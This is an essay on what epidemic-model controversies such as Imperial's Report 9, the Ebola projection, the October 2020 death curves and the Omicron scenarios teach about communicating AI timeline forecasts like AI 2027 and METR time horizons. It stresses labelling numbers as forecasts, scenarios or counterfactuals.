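# Lessons from Pandemic Model Controversies for the Credibility of AI Risk Forecasts

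## How epidemic models and AI forecasts turn assumptions into numbers

An epidemic model is a set of equations, or a computer program built on them, that estimates how many people a disease will infect, how fast it will spread, and how many people it will kill. An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will pass a stated level of ability, such as doing the work of a software engineer or an AI researcher. Governments, companies and the public want both estimates while there is still time to act, which is when data are scarcest. Both therefore tend to come from assumption-driven models, whose output depends mainly on inputs and structure that the modelers chose because there were too few observations to determine them.

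During the COVID-19 pandemic, British and American officials received figures from epidemic modellers while deciding whether to close schools and keep people at home. The figures came under intense public scrutiny, and people have argued ever since about whether they deserved their influence. AI forecasters now publish similar numbers about when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The pandemic record shows how such numbers gain and lose public trust, though it can't settle whether the AI forecasts are right. That record is hard to interpret without knowing where the numbers come from.

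### The arithmetic of an epidemic

The simplest epidemic model needs two parameters, which are numbers the modeller supplies. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. With an R0 of 2.4, one case leads to an average of 2.4 new cases, which lead to about 6 more, which lead to about 14 more. The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. It is usually lower than the death rate among confirmed cases, since testing misses many mild infections.

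Growth at that pace slows as the virus runs out of people to infect. Once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune (58% when R0 is 2.4), each case produces fewer than one new case on average and the epidemic shrinks. It still has some way to run, because many people are infectious at that moment and go on infecting others. The eventual total comes from the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

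Here z is the share of the population that catches the virus by the end of the epidemic. The equation assumes that people mix at random. Each infected person makes on average R0 contacts of the kind that pass the virus on, so the average person receives R0 × z such contacts over the whole epidemic. If the contacts fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R0 × z). The share of people who escape is 1 − z, and setting the two equal gives the equation.

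Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value, calculate the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. With R0 = 2.4 and a first guess of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.70. Using 0.70 gives 0.81, and further rounds give 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88, where the value settles.

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published an estimate of 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain. The team's calculation was far more elaborate, but multiplying the population by the same two parameters, the share of people infected and the fatality rate, gives nearly the same result. Great Britain had roughly 65 million people in 2020. If 88% of them caught the virus, about 57 million people would be infected, and a fatality rate of 0.9% would mean about 514,000 deaths.

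### Report 9

That figure appears in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), widely known as "Report 9" because it was the ninth in a series from Imperial's COVID-19 team. Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures such as home isolation and school closure, which reduce contact between people when there is no vaccine or drug.

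The team adapted a simulation it had built years earlier for pandemic influenza. The simulation is now called CovidSim, and its code later became the subject of a separate dispute. The program fills a virtual country with individuals, assigns them to households, schools and workplaces using census and commuting data, and lets the virus pass between those who meet. In the simulation, about a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and the rest in the wider community.

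The inputs varied in quality, as one would expect ten weeks into a new disease. Ferguson and colleagues based R0 on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, using a baseline of 2.4 and a range of 2.0 to 2.6. Their fatality rate of 0.9% (95% credible interval 0.4% to 1.4%) came from a subset of Chinese cases, adjusted for the age of the British population. They assumed that 4.4% of infections would need a hospital bed and that 30% of those patients would need critical care, basing the second figure on early reports from three countries. They also assumed, based on expert clinical opinion, that half the patients in critical care would die.

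The match between the two-parameter equation and the simulation depends on the choice of R0. The table compares the deaths calculated from the equation, using a population of 65 million and a fatality rate of 0.9%, with the simulated deaths when nobody does anything.

| R0 | Share infected (final-size equation) | Deaths (final-size equation) | Deaths (Ferguson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 80% | 466,000 | 410,000 |
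| 2.2 | 84% | 494,000 | 460,000 |
| 2.4 | 88% | 514,000 | 510,000 |
| 2.6 | 90% | 529,000 | 550,000 |

So the near-perfect match at 2.4 is partly luck. At that value, the virus infects 81% of the population in the simulation, compared with 88% in the equation, probably because people keep meeting the same family and classmates, many of whom have already been infected. Using 81% in the calculation would lower the number of deaths to about 474,000. Rounding in the 0.9% fatality rate, or the ages of the people infected, presumably accounts for the difference.

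Still, both columns stay near half a million across the whole range of R0. The fatality rate matters much more because the death total is proportional to it. At the two ends of its credible interval, 514,000 deaths would become about 228,000 or 800,000. To argue for a much lower headline number, a critic had to dispute either the fatality rate or the premise that people would carry on as normal. Ferguson and colleagues themselves called the absence of any control measures or spontaneous change in behaviour unlikely.

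The rest of the paper compares possible government responses. With no action, deaths would peak after about three months, demand for critical care beds would reach more than 30 times the supply, and 2.2 million people in the United States would die. That death toll excludes any extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals.

"Mitigation" means slowing the epidemic without stopping it. The best package the team found combined isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households and social distancing by people over 70. In the model, this cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds and halved deaths. About 250,000 people in Great Britain would still have died, and peak demand would still have been eight times the available surge capacity.

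"Suppression" aims to reduce the number of new infections per case to below 1 and keep it there. It combines social distancing by the whole population with case isolation and either household quarantine or the closure of schools and universities. Over two years, at an R0 of 2.4, simulated deaths under suppression ranged from 8,700 to 98,000, depending on the combination of measures and how early each round of restrictions began. The epidemic would return if governments relaxed the restrictions, so social distancing would have to be in force for at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more.

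Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They wrote that this conclusion was only days old in Britain. The estimate of how many critical care beds the epidemic would need had just doubled, based on experience in Italy and in British hospitals, and the National Health Service had become surer of how few beds it could add. On the day the paper came out, the British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home.

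The paper is better described as informing the government's change of policy than as causing it. On its web page for the paper, the government stated that the work had informed policymaking and called it the best assessment of the evidence at the time. Officials had been receiving the results through advisory committees for weeks before publication. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the public inquiry into the pandemic that he had no meetings or discussions with ministers at any point. Italy's experience and the number of hospital beds pushed policy in the same direction, and would have done so without a simulation.

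### The arithmetic of a timeline

A compute-based AI timeline starts from a different regularity, which is that AI models trained with more arithmetic operations have generally been more capable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives about 3 × 10^23 training operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (2023). Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware, so forecasters often use effective compute, the computing used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

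Now suppose that AI will reach some milestone at a certain level of effective compute, and that effective compute grows by the same factor every year. The date follows from one line:

years = log(required compute / present compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

The logarithms count multiplications. A millionfold gap is six factors of ten, so tenfold yearly growth closes it in six years. Fourfold yearly growth covers only 0.6 of a factor of ten each year, so closing the gap takes about ten years.

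| Gap between required and present compute | Tenfold growth a year | Fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 6 years | 10 years |

Neither growth rate is outlandish. Raw compute grew by a factor of about 67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in roughly three years, or a little over fourfold a year. If better algorithms also made each operation two and a half times as useful every year, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year.

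The AI forecast is less sensitive to errors in its inputs than the epidemic calculation. Doubling the infection fatality rate doubles the projected deaths, but multiplying the required compute by a thousand moves the forecast date by only three to five years, because the date depends on the logarithm of compute. This lower sensitivity matters because nobody has measured the required compute. Ferguson and colleagues could estimate R0 from an outbreak that was already under way, but there is no earlier case of an AI replacing a company's researchers from which to estimate the compute needed.

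The formula also assumes that the growth factor stays constant. This is a structural assumption, meaning a choice about the model's form. If AI begins to speed up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before, and then no parameter values would make the formula correct. Much of the criticism of *AI 2027* concerned its use of an accelerating curve like this.

Some forecasters use calculations nearly this simple. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Their short method tracks "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. In Kokotajlo's median inputs, uplift is 2 today and 20 at the milestone, and uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings,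 or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts the milestone in May 2028.

The same three people also considered a larger model and other evidence, and their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They work together and share a model, but their dates differ because they hold different beliefs about its inputs and weight its methods differently.

### What METR measures, and what *AI 2027* is

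The larger model originally took its milestone from the time horizon, a measure that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the AI completes on half its attempts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the AI several times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the human's. An eight-hour horizon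 doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of somebody's job, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while most jobs depend on context and other people.

In METR's original paper, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024, with a doubling time that METR (2026) put at 109 days on its original tasks and 89 days on an enlarged set. Estimates for individual models are less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had so few very long tasks. There is also some doubt about whether equal steps on METR's graph are always equal steps in ability, because *On the estimation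 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story with forecasting models attached. Its five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superhuman AI. The story has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, and said their goal was predictive accuracy. The numbers are in separate supplements. One of these, *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does the programming in AI research far faster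 than a company's best engineers. Different forecasters gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033, with ranges that ran to 2040 or past 2050. The story shows only one path from this wide range, in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, one of the most likely single years in the attached models.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Epidemics and AI progress both involve exponential growth, at least for a time. Report 9 assumed that about 6.5 days pass between one infection and the next in a chain. With an R0 of 2.4, infections then double about every five days, and a week's delay multiplies them by about two and a half. The usual argument for acting on a rough model is that waiting for better data does more harm with every doubling. This argument also applies to AI, but it is incomplete there, because what doubles is compute or a score on a set of tasks, rather than the harm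 itself or something very near it, as in an epidemic. A forecaster needs further assumptions to predict job losses or a catastrophe from those measures.

Early data are sparse in both fields. *Chapter 5: modelling* (2023), part of an independent report on the pandemic published by the British government, says that modellers initially worked from first principles with scraps of evidence from China and the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with an outbreak on board. A disclaimer added to the supplement of the forecast *AI 2027* in December 2025 says that the supplement relied substantially on intuitive judgment because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively."

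People can act on an epidemic projection or an AI forecast and so change the outcome, and this similarity causes the most trouble afterwards. The projection of half a million deaths assumed that Britain took no action. Britain did act, so no later death count can confirm or refute the figure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The prediction assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same post calls for one, and if the industry does slow down, the prediction can't be tested.

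The comparison between epidemic models and AI forecasts is weakest on mechanism. Epidemiologists know how a respiratory virus spreads: an infectious person meets a susceptible one, and each infection leaves fewer people to infect. Even before any data come in, they know that the number of people infected cannot exceed the population. They knew least about how the public would behave, and Ferguson and colleagues wrote that the effect of the measures they modelled depended critically on how people responded. In AI, the mechanism itself is uncertain, because there is no accepted theory of how much compute a given ability requires, or of whether more compute would produce it at all. The formula for the number of years until a milestone also has no upper limit, and it gives a date for any milestone.

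AI forecasters also have no past cases to work from, because transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, has never happened. Report 9 could draw on the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, on surveys of who meets whom, and on a simulation that reproduced infection rates in children from earlier outbreaks. Kokotajlo and colleagues called their task impossible and likened it to predicting a third world war in 2027, but with less history to go on. Earlier technologies have transformed economies, but none automated the research that produced its next version.

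Epidemic forecasts can also be checked against outcomes sooner than AI forecasts can. From May 2020 to April 2022, British modelling groups issued a joint weekly estimate of how many people each case was infecting, drawn from at least three models and often more than ten, while data on hospital admissions and deaths kept arriving. AI forecasters get a new measurement every few weeks or months, and it is a measurement of a proxy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam acknowledges possible replies, including that Anthropic, which has released less, may be far ahead of both. Even so, this disagreement about what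 AI can do today is much larger than the uncertainty epidemiologists faced about the fatality rate in March 2020, when the top of the credible interval was three and a half times the bottom.

New evidence sometimes changes AI forecasts. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier in November 2026 because METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. They calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model three months earlier. This evidence is about the growth rate, though, and the other half of the formula, the amount of compute that the milestone requires, remains a guess until somebody reaches it.

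## State whether the number is a forecast, a scenario or a counterfactual

A figure such as "half a million deaths" can be a forecast, a scenario or a counterfactual, and a reader who doesn't know which can't judge whether it was wrong. A forecast is what the author expects to happen, with a probability. Events can test it, although a single event is usually weak evidence. A scenario describes what would happen if stated conditions held, and its author doesn't claim that they will. When the conditions fail, as they did for Report 9's "do nothing" estimate, we learn little about the model from the outcome. A counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the estimate is only as good as the model's fit to what did happen and the assumptions used to extrapolate from it.

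Modellers have lost a good deal of trust because people confused forecasts, scenarios and counterfactuals. Hostile or hurried readers caused some of the confusion, but in most of the well-known cases the people who published the number had also left out information that a careful reader needed.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014, when an Ebola epidemic was growing fast in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) released *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the paper gave the projection as about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The modellers assumed 2.5 true cases for every reported one, according to Infection Control Today, a trade publication.

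Both figures were conditional on no further help arriving and communities not changing their behaviour. That condition was already false when they were published, because the modellers used data from August and did not count the American relief effort then under way. They also modelled a strong response, in which about 70% of patients went to treatment units or an equivalent and burial teams handled the dead safely. In that run, transmission dropped substantially by mid-January. A later CDC account, *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, sets the two runs side by side, and together they supported opening treatment beds quickly.

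The epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases, counting neighbouring Guinea as well. Because that count covers only reported cases, it should be compared with the estimate of 550,000, which is about 19 times as high, rather than with 1.4 million, which is about fifty times as high. The conditions assumed in the estimates also no longer held by then. In a second *Questions and Answers* (2015), the CDC explained that its first estimates showed what could happen if nobody did anything to slow the disease, and that treatment units, home care kits and public education had since been introduced.

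In the same month, the blog emptywheel (2015) praised the modellers for a "remarkable achievement", when about 21,000 cases had been counted. The same record can therefore look like a failure or a success. Neither reading is safe, because case counts alone can't show how much of the gap between 550,000 and the outcome came from the response and how much from growth that would have slowed anyway. Anyone who credits the response with preventing half a million cases is treating the scenario as a counterfactual, which needs its own evidence.

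### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown for England at a televised briefing. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a slide with four curves of daily deaths through the coming winter, each from a different group of modellers. The highest curve peaked above 4,000 a day. The curves were labelled in capital letters as "scenarios - not predictions or forecasts" (UK Government, *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020*, 2020).

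The slide therefore stated the type of claim but omitted most of the conditions, which appear in *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) by SPI-M-O, the committee of academic modellers that advised the government. Its groups had produced the curves between 9 and 19 October to help officials draw up a new reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible scenario used for planning. They assumed that each case would infect 1.3 to 1.5 others at the start, that transmission would rise by about 10% in winter, and that the government would add nothing to the restrictions of early October. The curves therefore left out the local tiers that began in the middle of the month. The committee drew only the broad conclusion that, without a change of policy, the epidemic would be large, at around 2,000 deaths a day (half the number people remembered), and would peak in December.

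Two days after the briefing, Howdon and Heneghan (2020) pointed out in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths* that part of each curve covered dates that had already passed. They had no access to the data behind the chart, so they used software to read approximate values for 1 November off the image.

| Modelling group | Deaths in England on 1 November, read from the chart |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
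| Imperial College London | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 |
| Warwick | 234 |
| Actual average | just over 200 |

Two of the curves were close and two were well off, with the one behind the headlines about five times too high. In their regular forecasts through October, the Cambridge modellers had already lowered their projections from 588 deaths for 30 October to 324 for the 31st and then, by 28 October, to 241 for 5 November. The BBC reported in *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* that this lower estimate existed before the briefing, and that the advisers were understood to have used the old chart in the meetings that led to the lockdown.

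Neil Ferguson defended the curves in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, arguing that a reasonable worst case should be pessimistic and that the groups had deliberately assumed the tiers would do very little. This is a fair defence of producing the curves in early October, but a weaker defence of showing them to the public on the 31st. Anyone can compare a curve with the data for dates that have passed, whatever the curve is called. Ferguson added that hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days. At that pace, deaths would take almost six weeks to rise from 200 to 1,000 a day, so the top curve was about six weeks ahead of actual deaths.

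Three days after the briefing, Members of Parliament questioned Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020). Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, observed that one slide showed deaths at two to four times their spring peak, while the next showed hospital admissions rising by only about a quarter. Vallance replied that the second slide was a six-week projection and the one to rely on. He conceded that the highest curve was an outlier, denied that anyone had discredited it, and said he regretted it if it had not been clear that the curve was a scenario. Another member, Carol Monaghan, complained that Vallance had called his own figures a prediction minutes earlier, which made the distinction hard for the public to follow.

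The committee of modellers had a good reason for preferring six weeks. Infections that have already happened determine most of what follows over the next three weeks. By six weeks the unknown effect of recent restrictions shows up, and after that small differences in assumptions compound. Whitty's argument was simpler and needed hardly any modelling. English hospitals had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the start of October and over 10,000 on the day of the hearing. Much of the debate was about the chart, even though the case for acting was stronger than the chart itself.

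On 5 November, the UK Statistics Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, rebuked the government over openness rather than accuracy. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, it objected that the government had published the sources for the slides three days late, and that Johnson had cited the reasonable worst case although nobody had openly shared its data and assumptions. In *Ed Humpherson to Sir Patrick Vallance*, the regulator's head asked officials to release a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time as they refer to it in public. Vallance replied the next day, in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* (2020), that his side had published more than 400 documents and that delays could arise because his office did not own the data.

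Chris Dent, a statistician at Edinburgh who has presented models to the energy industry, doubts that a caveat is enough. In *Improving Covid-19 Data and Evidence Communication*, Dent writes that audiences treat a single scenario as a prediction whatever the presenter tells them. Dent recommends showing an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, with a written report that explains how to interpret them. Dent considered the complaint about the 1,000 deaths legitimate. Perhaps the modellers meant that such a wave might come later than drawn, but nobody had told the audience that.

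Daily deaths in England did pass 1,000 in January 2021. By then a more infectious variant had arrived and the restrictions had changed several times, so the January peak can't settle the argument over the chart.

### The Omicron scenarios

When Omicron was spreading through Britain, the same committee labelled its numbers more carefully but ended up in a more bitter dispute. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021) contained a table of possible peaks in England. Under "Plan B", the rules then in force on masks, working from home and entry to large venues, deaths would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day. Two stricter sets of rules lowered the range to 500 to 3,000 and to 200 to 2,000. The committee warned above the table that these were not forecasts or predictions.

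In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked the chair, Graham Medley, why the modellers had not included a case in which Omicron was mild. "We generally model what we are asked to model," Medley answered, adding that decision-makers are mostly interested in situations that call for a decision. Nelson took this to mean that ministers might never see an equally plausible future in which they needed to do nothing.

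Nelson's evidence was a calculation by the bank J.P. Morgan, which had reworked a study from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. In the study's most pessimistic scenario, the number of beds filled by COVID-19 patients at the end of January would be about 107% of the peak a year earlier. J.P. Morgan's *UK government's COVID-19 advisor describes a bleak mid winter* (2021) halved the share of infected people who go to hospital, which lowered the figure to 57%. It then also cut the average stay from eight days to three, which lowered the figure to 34%. Nelson described this as tweaking one assumption, but the low figure he quoted requires both changes.

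The charge against the LSHTM paper is largely correct. Barnard, Davies and colleagues built four scenarios in *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England* by combining two levels of immune escape (how well the variant evades existing immunity) with two levels of booster effectiveness. Projected deaths from December to April ranged from 24,700 to 74,800. All four scenarios gave Omicron the same baseline severity as the earlier Delta variant. The sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its assumptions change, covered the number of imported infections and the uptake and speed of boosters. It did not cover severity, although the paper's discussion names clinical severity as a particular uncertainty.

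But many critics missed that "the same severity" meant the same severity in people with no immunity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either variant sends 2% of infected people without immunity to hospital and 0.4% of those with some. If half of those who catch Delta have some immunity, 1.2% of them go to hospital. If Omicron evades immunity more easily, so that 80% of those who catch it have some, only 0.72% do. Omicron then looks 40% milder, though it is just as severe in people without immunity. In the LSHTM model, this effect roughly halved the share of younger people who went to hospital. The South African reports of mild illness might have reflected the same effect, since most people there had already had the virus.

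Nelson's charge doesn't hold for the table of 600 to 6,000 deaths. The table drew on a second model, from the University of Warwick, which the modellers there had run with severities from 10% to 100% of Delta's. According to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021), the table used the runs at 20% to 50%. Even at 20%, Warwick's model gave a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 hospital admissions a day, compared with about 3,800 in January 2021. However, the statement gives that range in the remarks column of an annex, and the government published the statement on 23 December, five days after the table. On the table itself, the modellers listed severity among the uncertainties but didn't give the values they had used, so Nelson couldn't have found them there.

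Medley and five colleagues replied in The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021) that some groups had included a milder Omicron, that nobody could yet tell which scenarios were likelier, and that they had shown the government the best cases as well as the worst. Vallance wrote much the same in his Times piece, *It's not true COVID-19 modellers look only at worst outcomes* (2021), citing the range of 10% to 100%. Both replies are accurate about the modelling as a whole, but neither deals with the LSHTM paper on its own or with Medley's remark about what policymakers ask for. If modellers choose scenarios because those scenarios would force a decision, the spread between them doesn't show what will probably happen. By 22 December the LSHTM team had added runs at 70% of Delta's severity, and in *Omicron scenarios* Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) acknowledged "substantial confusion" over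 what equal severity meant.

Sam Freedman of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought that no one could in good faith read the committee's paper as a promise of doom. But in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, he also acknowledged that newspapers, and sometimes government spokespeople, had repeatedly passed off worst cases as predictions. The format of the committee's own statement can't have helped. The committee used a fixed scale of probability words, on which "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and applied that phrase to a forecast of 1,000 to 2,000 hospital admissions a day by New Year. The table of scenarios a few paragraphs later had no probabilities, and the committee's chairs explained in their next statement that they could not assign any.

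A scenario can be tested against what happened if its conditions hold, and here the main one did. England added no restrictions beyond Plan B, and average daily deaths peaked below 300, less than half the bottom of the range. The modellers had assumed that people would not become more cautious unprompted, but many did. Omicron was also milder. In a later statement released by the public inquiry into the pandemic, SPI-M-O attributed lower death rates in care homes to both vaccines and the variant's lower intrinsic severity.

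### The 23,000 deaths

A counterfactual raises a different problem because no later event can contradict it. In November 2025 the same inquiry reported on the government's decisions during the pandemic. Its executive summary said "modelling has established" that deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 would have been 48% lower, about 23,000 fewer, if ministers had ordered a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March, a week earlier than they did. The percentage came from evidence by Ferguson and an academic paper by Knock and colleagues. The inquiry's staff calculated the 23,000 themselves by subtracting the model's estimate of deaths from the actual number.

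In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry with two objections, while making clear that it was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions. One objection was that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" conveyed no uncertainty. A model's output has a statistical range around it, and the model's assumptions add further uncertainty that no range captures.

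The other objection was that the number covered more than the effect of an earlier lockdown. Voluntary measures began on 16 March, when the government asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and the lockdown followed on 23 March. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that in the model, both steps came a week earlier.

| | Voluntary measures | Mandatory lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
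| What the inquiry's sentence describes | 16 March | 16 March |
| What the model assumed | 9 March | 16 March |

In the model, people had already been cutting their contacts for a week when the lockdown began. Infections were growing exponentially that week, so an early reduction in contacts would have had a large effect, and the estimate of the lockdown's effect includes all of it. An estimate for the lockdown alone would presumably be lower, but nobody in the correspondence offered one.

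In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted the first objection. Connah wrote that "established" was too definitive and had been introduced when staff condensed an 800-page report. The full text stated more carefully that it was "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths. Connah conceded less on the second objection. Knock and colleagues had not made clear that their estimate involved the voluntary measures, as the regulator also acknowledged, and Connah thought Ferguson's confirmation did not change the position. The finding that the lockdown came a week too late rested on all the evidence, with the model as an illustration. The inquiry promised stronger checks on statistics in its summaries and put the letter on its website beside the report.

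That is a reasonable defence of the finding, but the number still doesn't estimate what a lockdown on 16 March would have achieved with everything else unchanged. The original paper did not spell out which measures it had moved, and a public inquiry with years to prepare did not correct this.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is harder to classify than any of the epidemic figures. It is written as a scenario, but Kokotajlo and colleagues also call it their best guess, which makes it a forecast too. Lifland, one of the five authors, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that working through the details is useful even when a particular version is improbable. If a story has ten developments and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

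The title of AI 2027 caused a more specific problem. Many readers took it to mean that the authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match human experts at almost any mental work, to arrive in 2027. The authors believed that 2027 was about the most likely single year, which is the mode of a probability distribution. When a distribution is skewed, the mode can be years away from the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Forecasts of when a technology will arrive are usually skewed, because it can't arrive in the past but may be delayed for decades.

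The following numbers are invented.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 17% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, because every other year has less than a 20% chance. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also say there is a 70% chance that the event won't happen by the end of 2027.

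*AI 2027* placed AGI about one year before Kokotajlo's median at publication and about four years before Lifland's. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, which the team recorded in a footnote without changing the story's dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the team's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives Lifland's median for AGI as 2031. On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to the top of the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

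Some newspapers added to the confusion when the AI Futures Project released a new model. The group complained that several had compared the old mode with the new model's central estimate and reported the difference as a delay. In the invented table, a forecaster who published the mode one year and the median the next would seem to have pushed the forecast back two years without changing any beliefs. Several newspapers also attributed the default date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs. The group had identified the inputs as Lifland's on the site, but it changed the default anyway. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

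There is a good case that *AI 2027* never claimed confidence about 2027. But it put the year in its title, where everyone would see it, and the medians where few would. The year was bound to be repeated more widely than the medians, and this was as easy to foresee as which of Vallance's curves the newspapers would print.

### A label for published numbers

Most of these disputes would have been shorter if each number had come with five facts: the type of claim, the conditions it depends on, the date of the data behind it, its probability, if it has one, and what the modellers left out. The table gives these facts for two of the figures.

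| | Highest curve, 31 October 2020 | 23,000 fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Scenario for worst-case planning | Counterfactual |
| Conditions | Each case infects 1.3 to 1.5 others at first; 10% more transmission in winter; no restrictions added after early October | Voluntary measures start on 9 March 2020 and lockdown on 16 March |
| Date | Modelled 9 to 19 October 2020 | Deaths up to 1 July 2020 |
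| Probability | None assigned | None; give the range around the 48% estimate |
| Left out | The tier system, and recent deaths, which were a fifth of the curve's level | The effect of moving the lockdown alone |

*AI 2027* could state in one line under its title that it is a forecast made in April 2025, in which 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI, Kokotajlo's median is 2028 and Lifland's is 2031. A forecaster who gives a date should always say whether it is the mode, the median or another statistic. Some modellers publish the date their model produces when every input is at its median, which the AI Futures Project notes can differ significantly from the median of the full set of simulations.

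The label has to be on the chart or in the sentence that people will copy. The inquiry put its careful wording in the full report, and the Omicron modellers put the severity values in an annex. The entry for what the modellers left out is the hardest to write, because they may not have noticed the omission, but critics will look for it first. In the Omicron dispute, one line giving the range of severities behind the table would have made Nelson's question unnecessary.

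## Find the assumptions that drive a timeline

A label that lists the conditions a number depends on doesn't show which ones matter. Most assumptions in a large model hardly affect the result, so arguing about them is mostly wasted effort. A few can shift a forecast date by many years or a death toll by tens of thousands, and modellers find these through sensitivity analysis.

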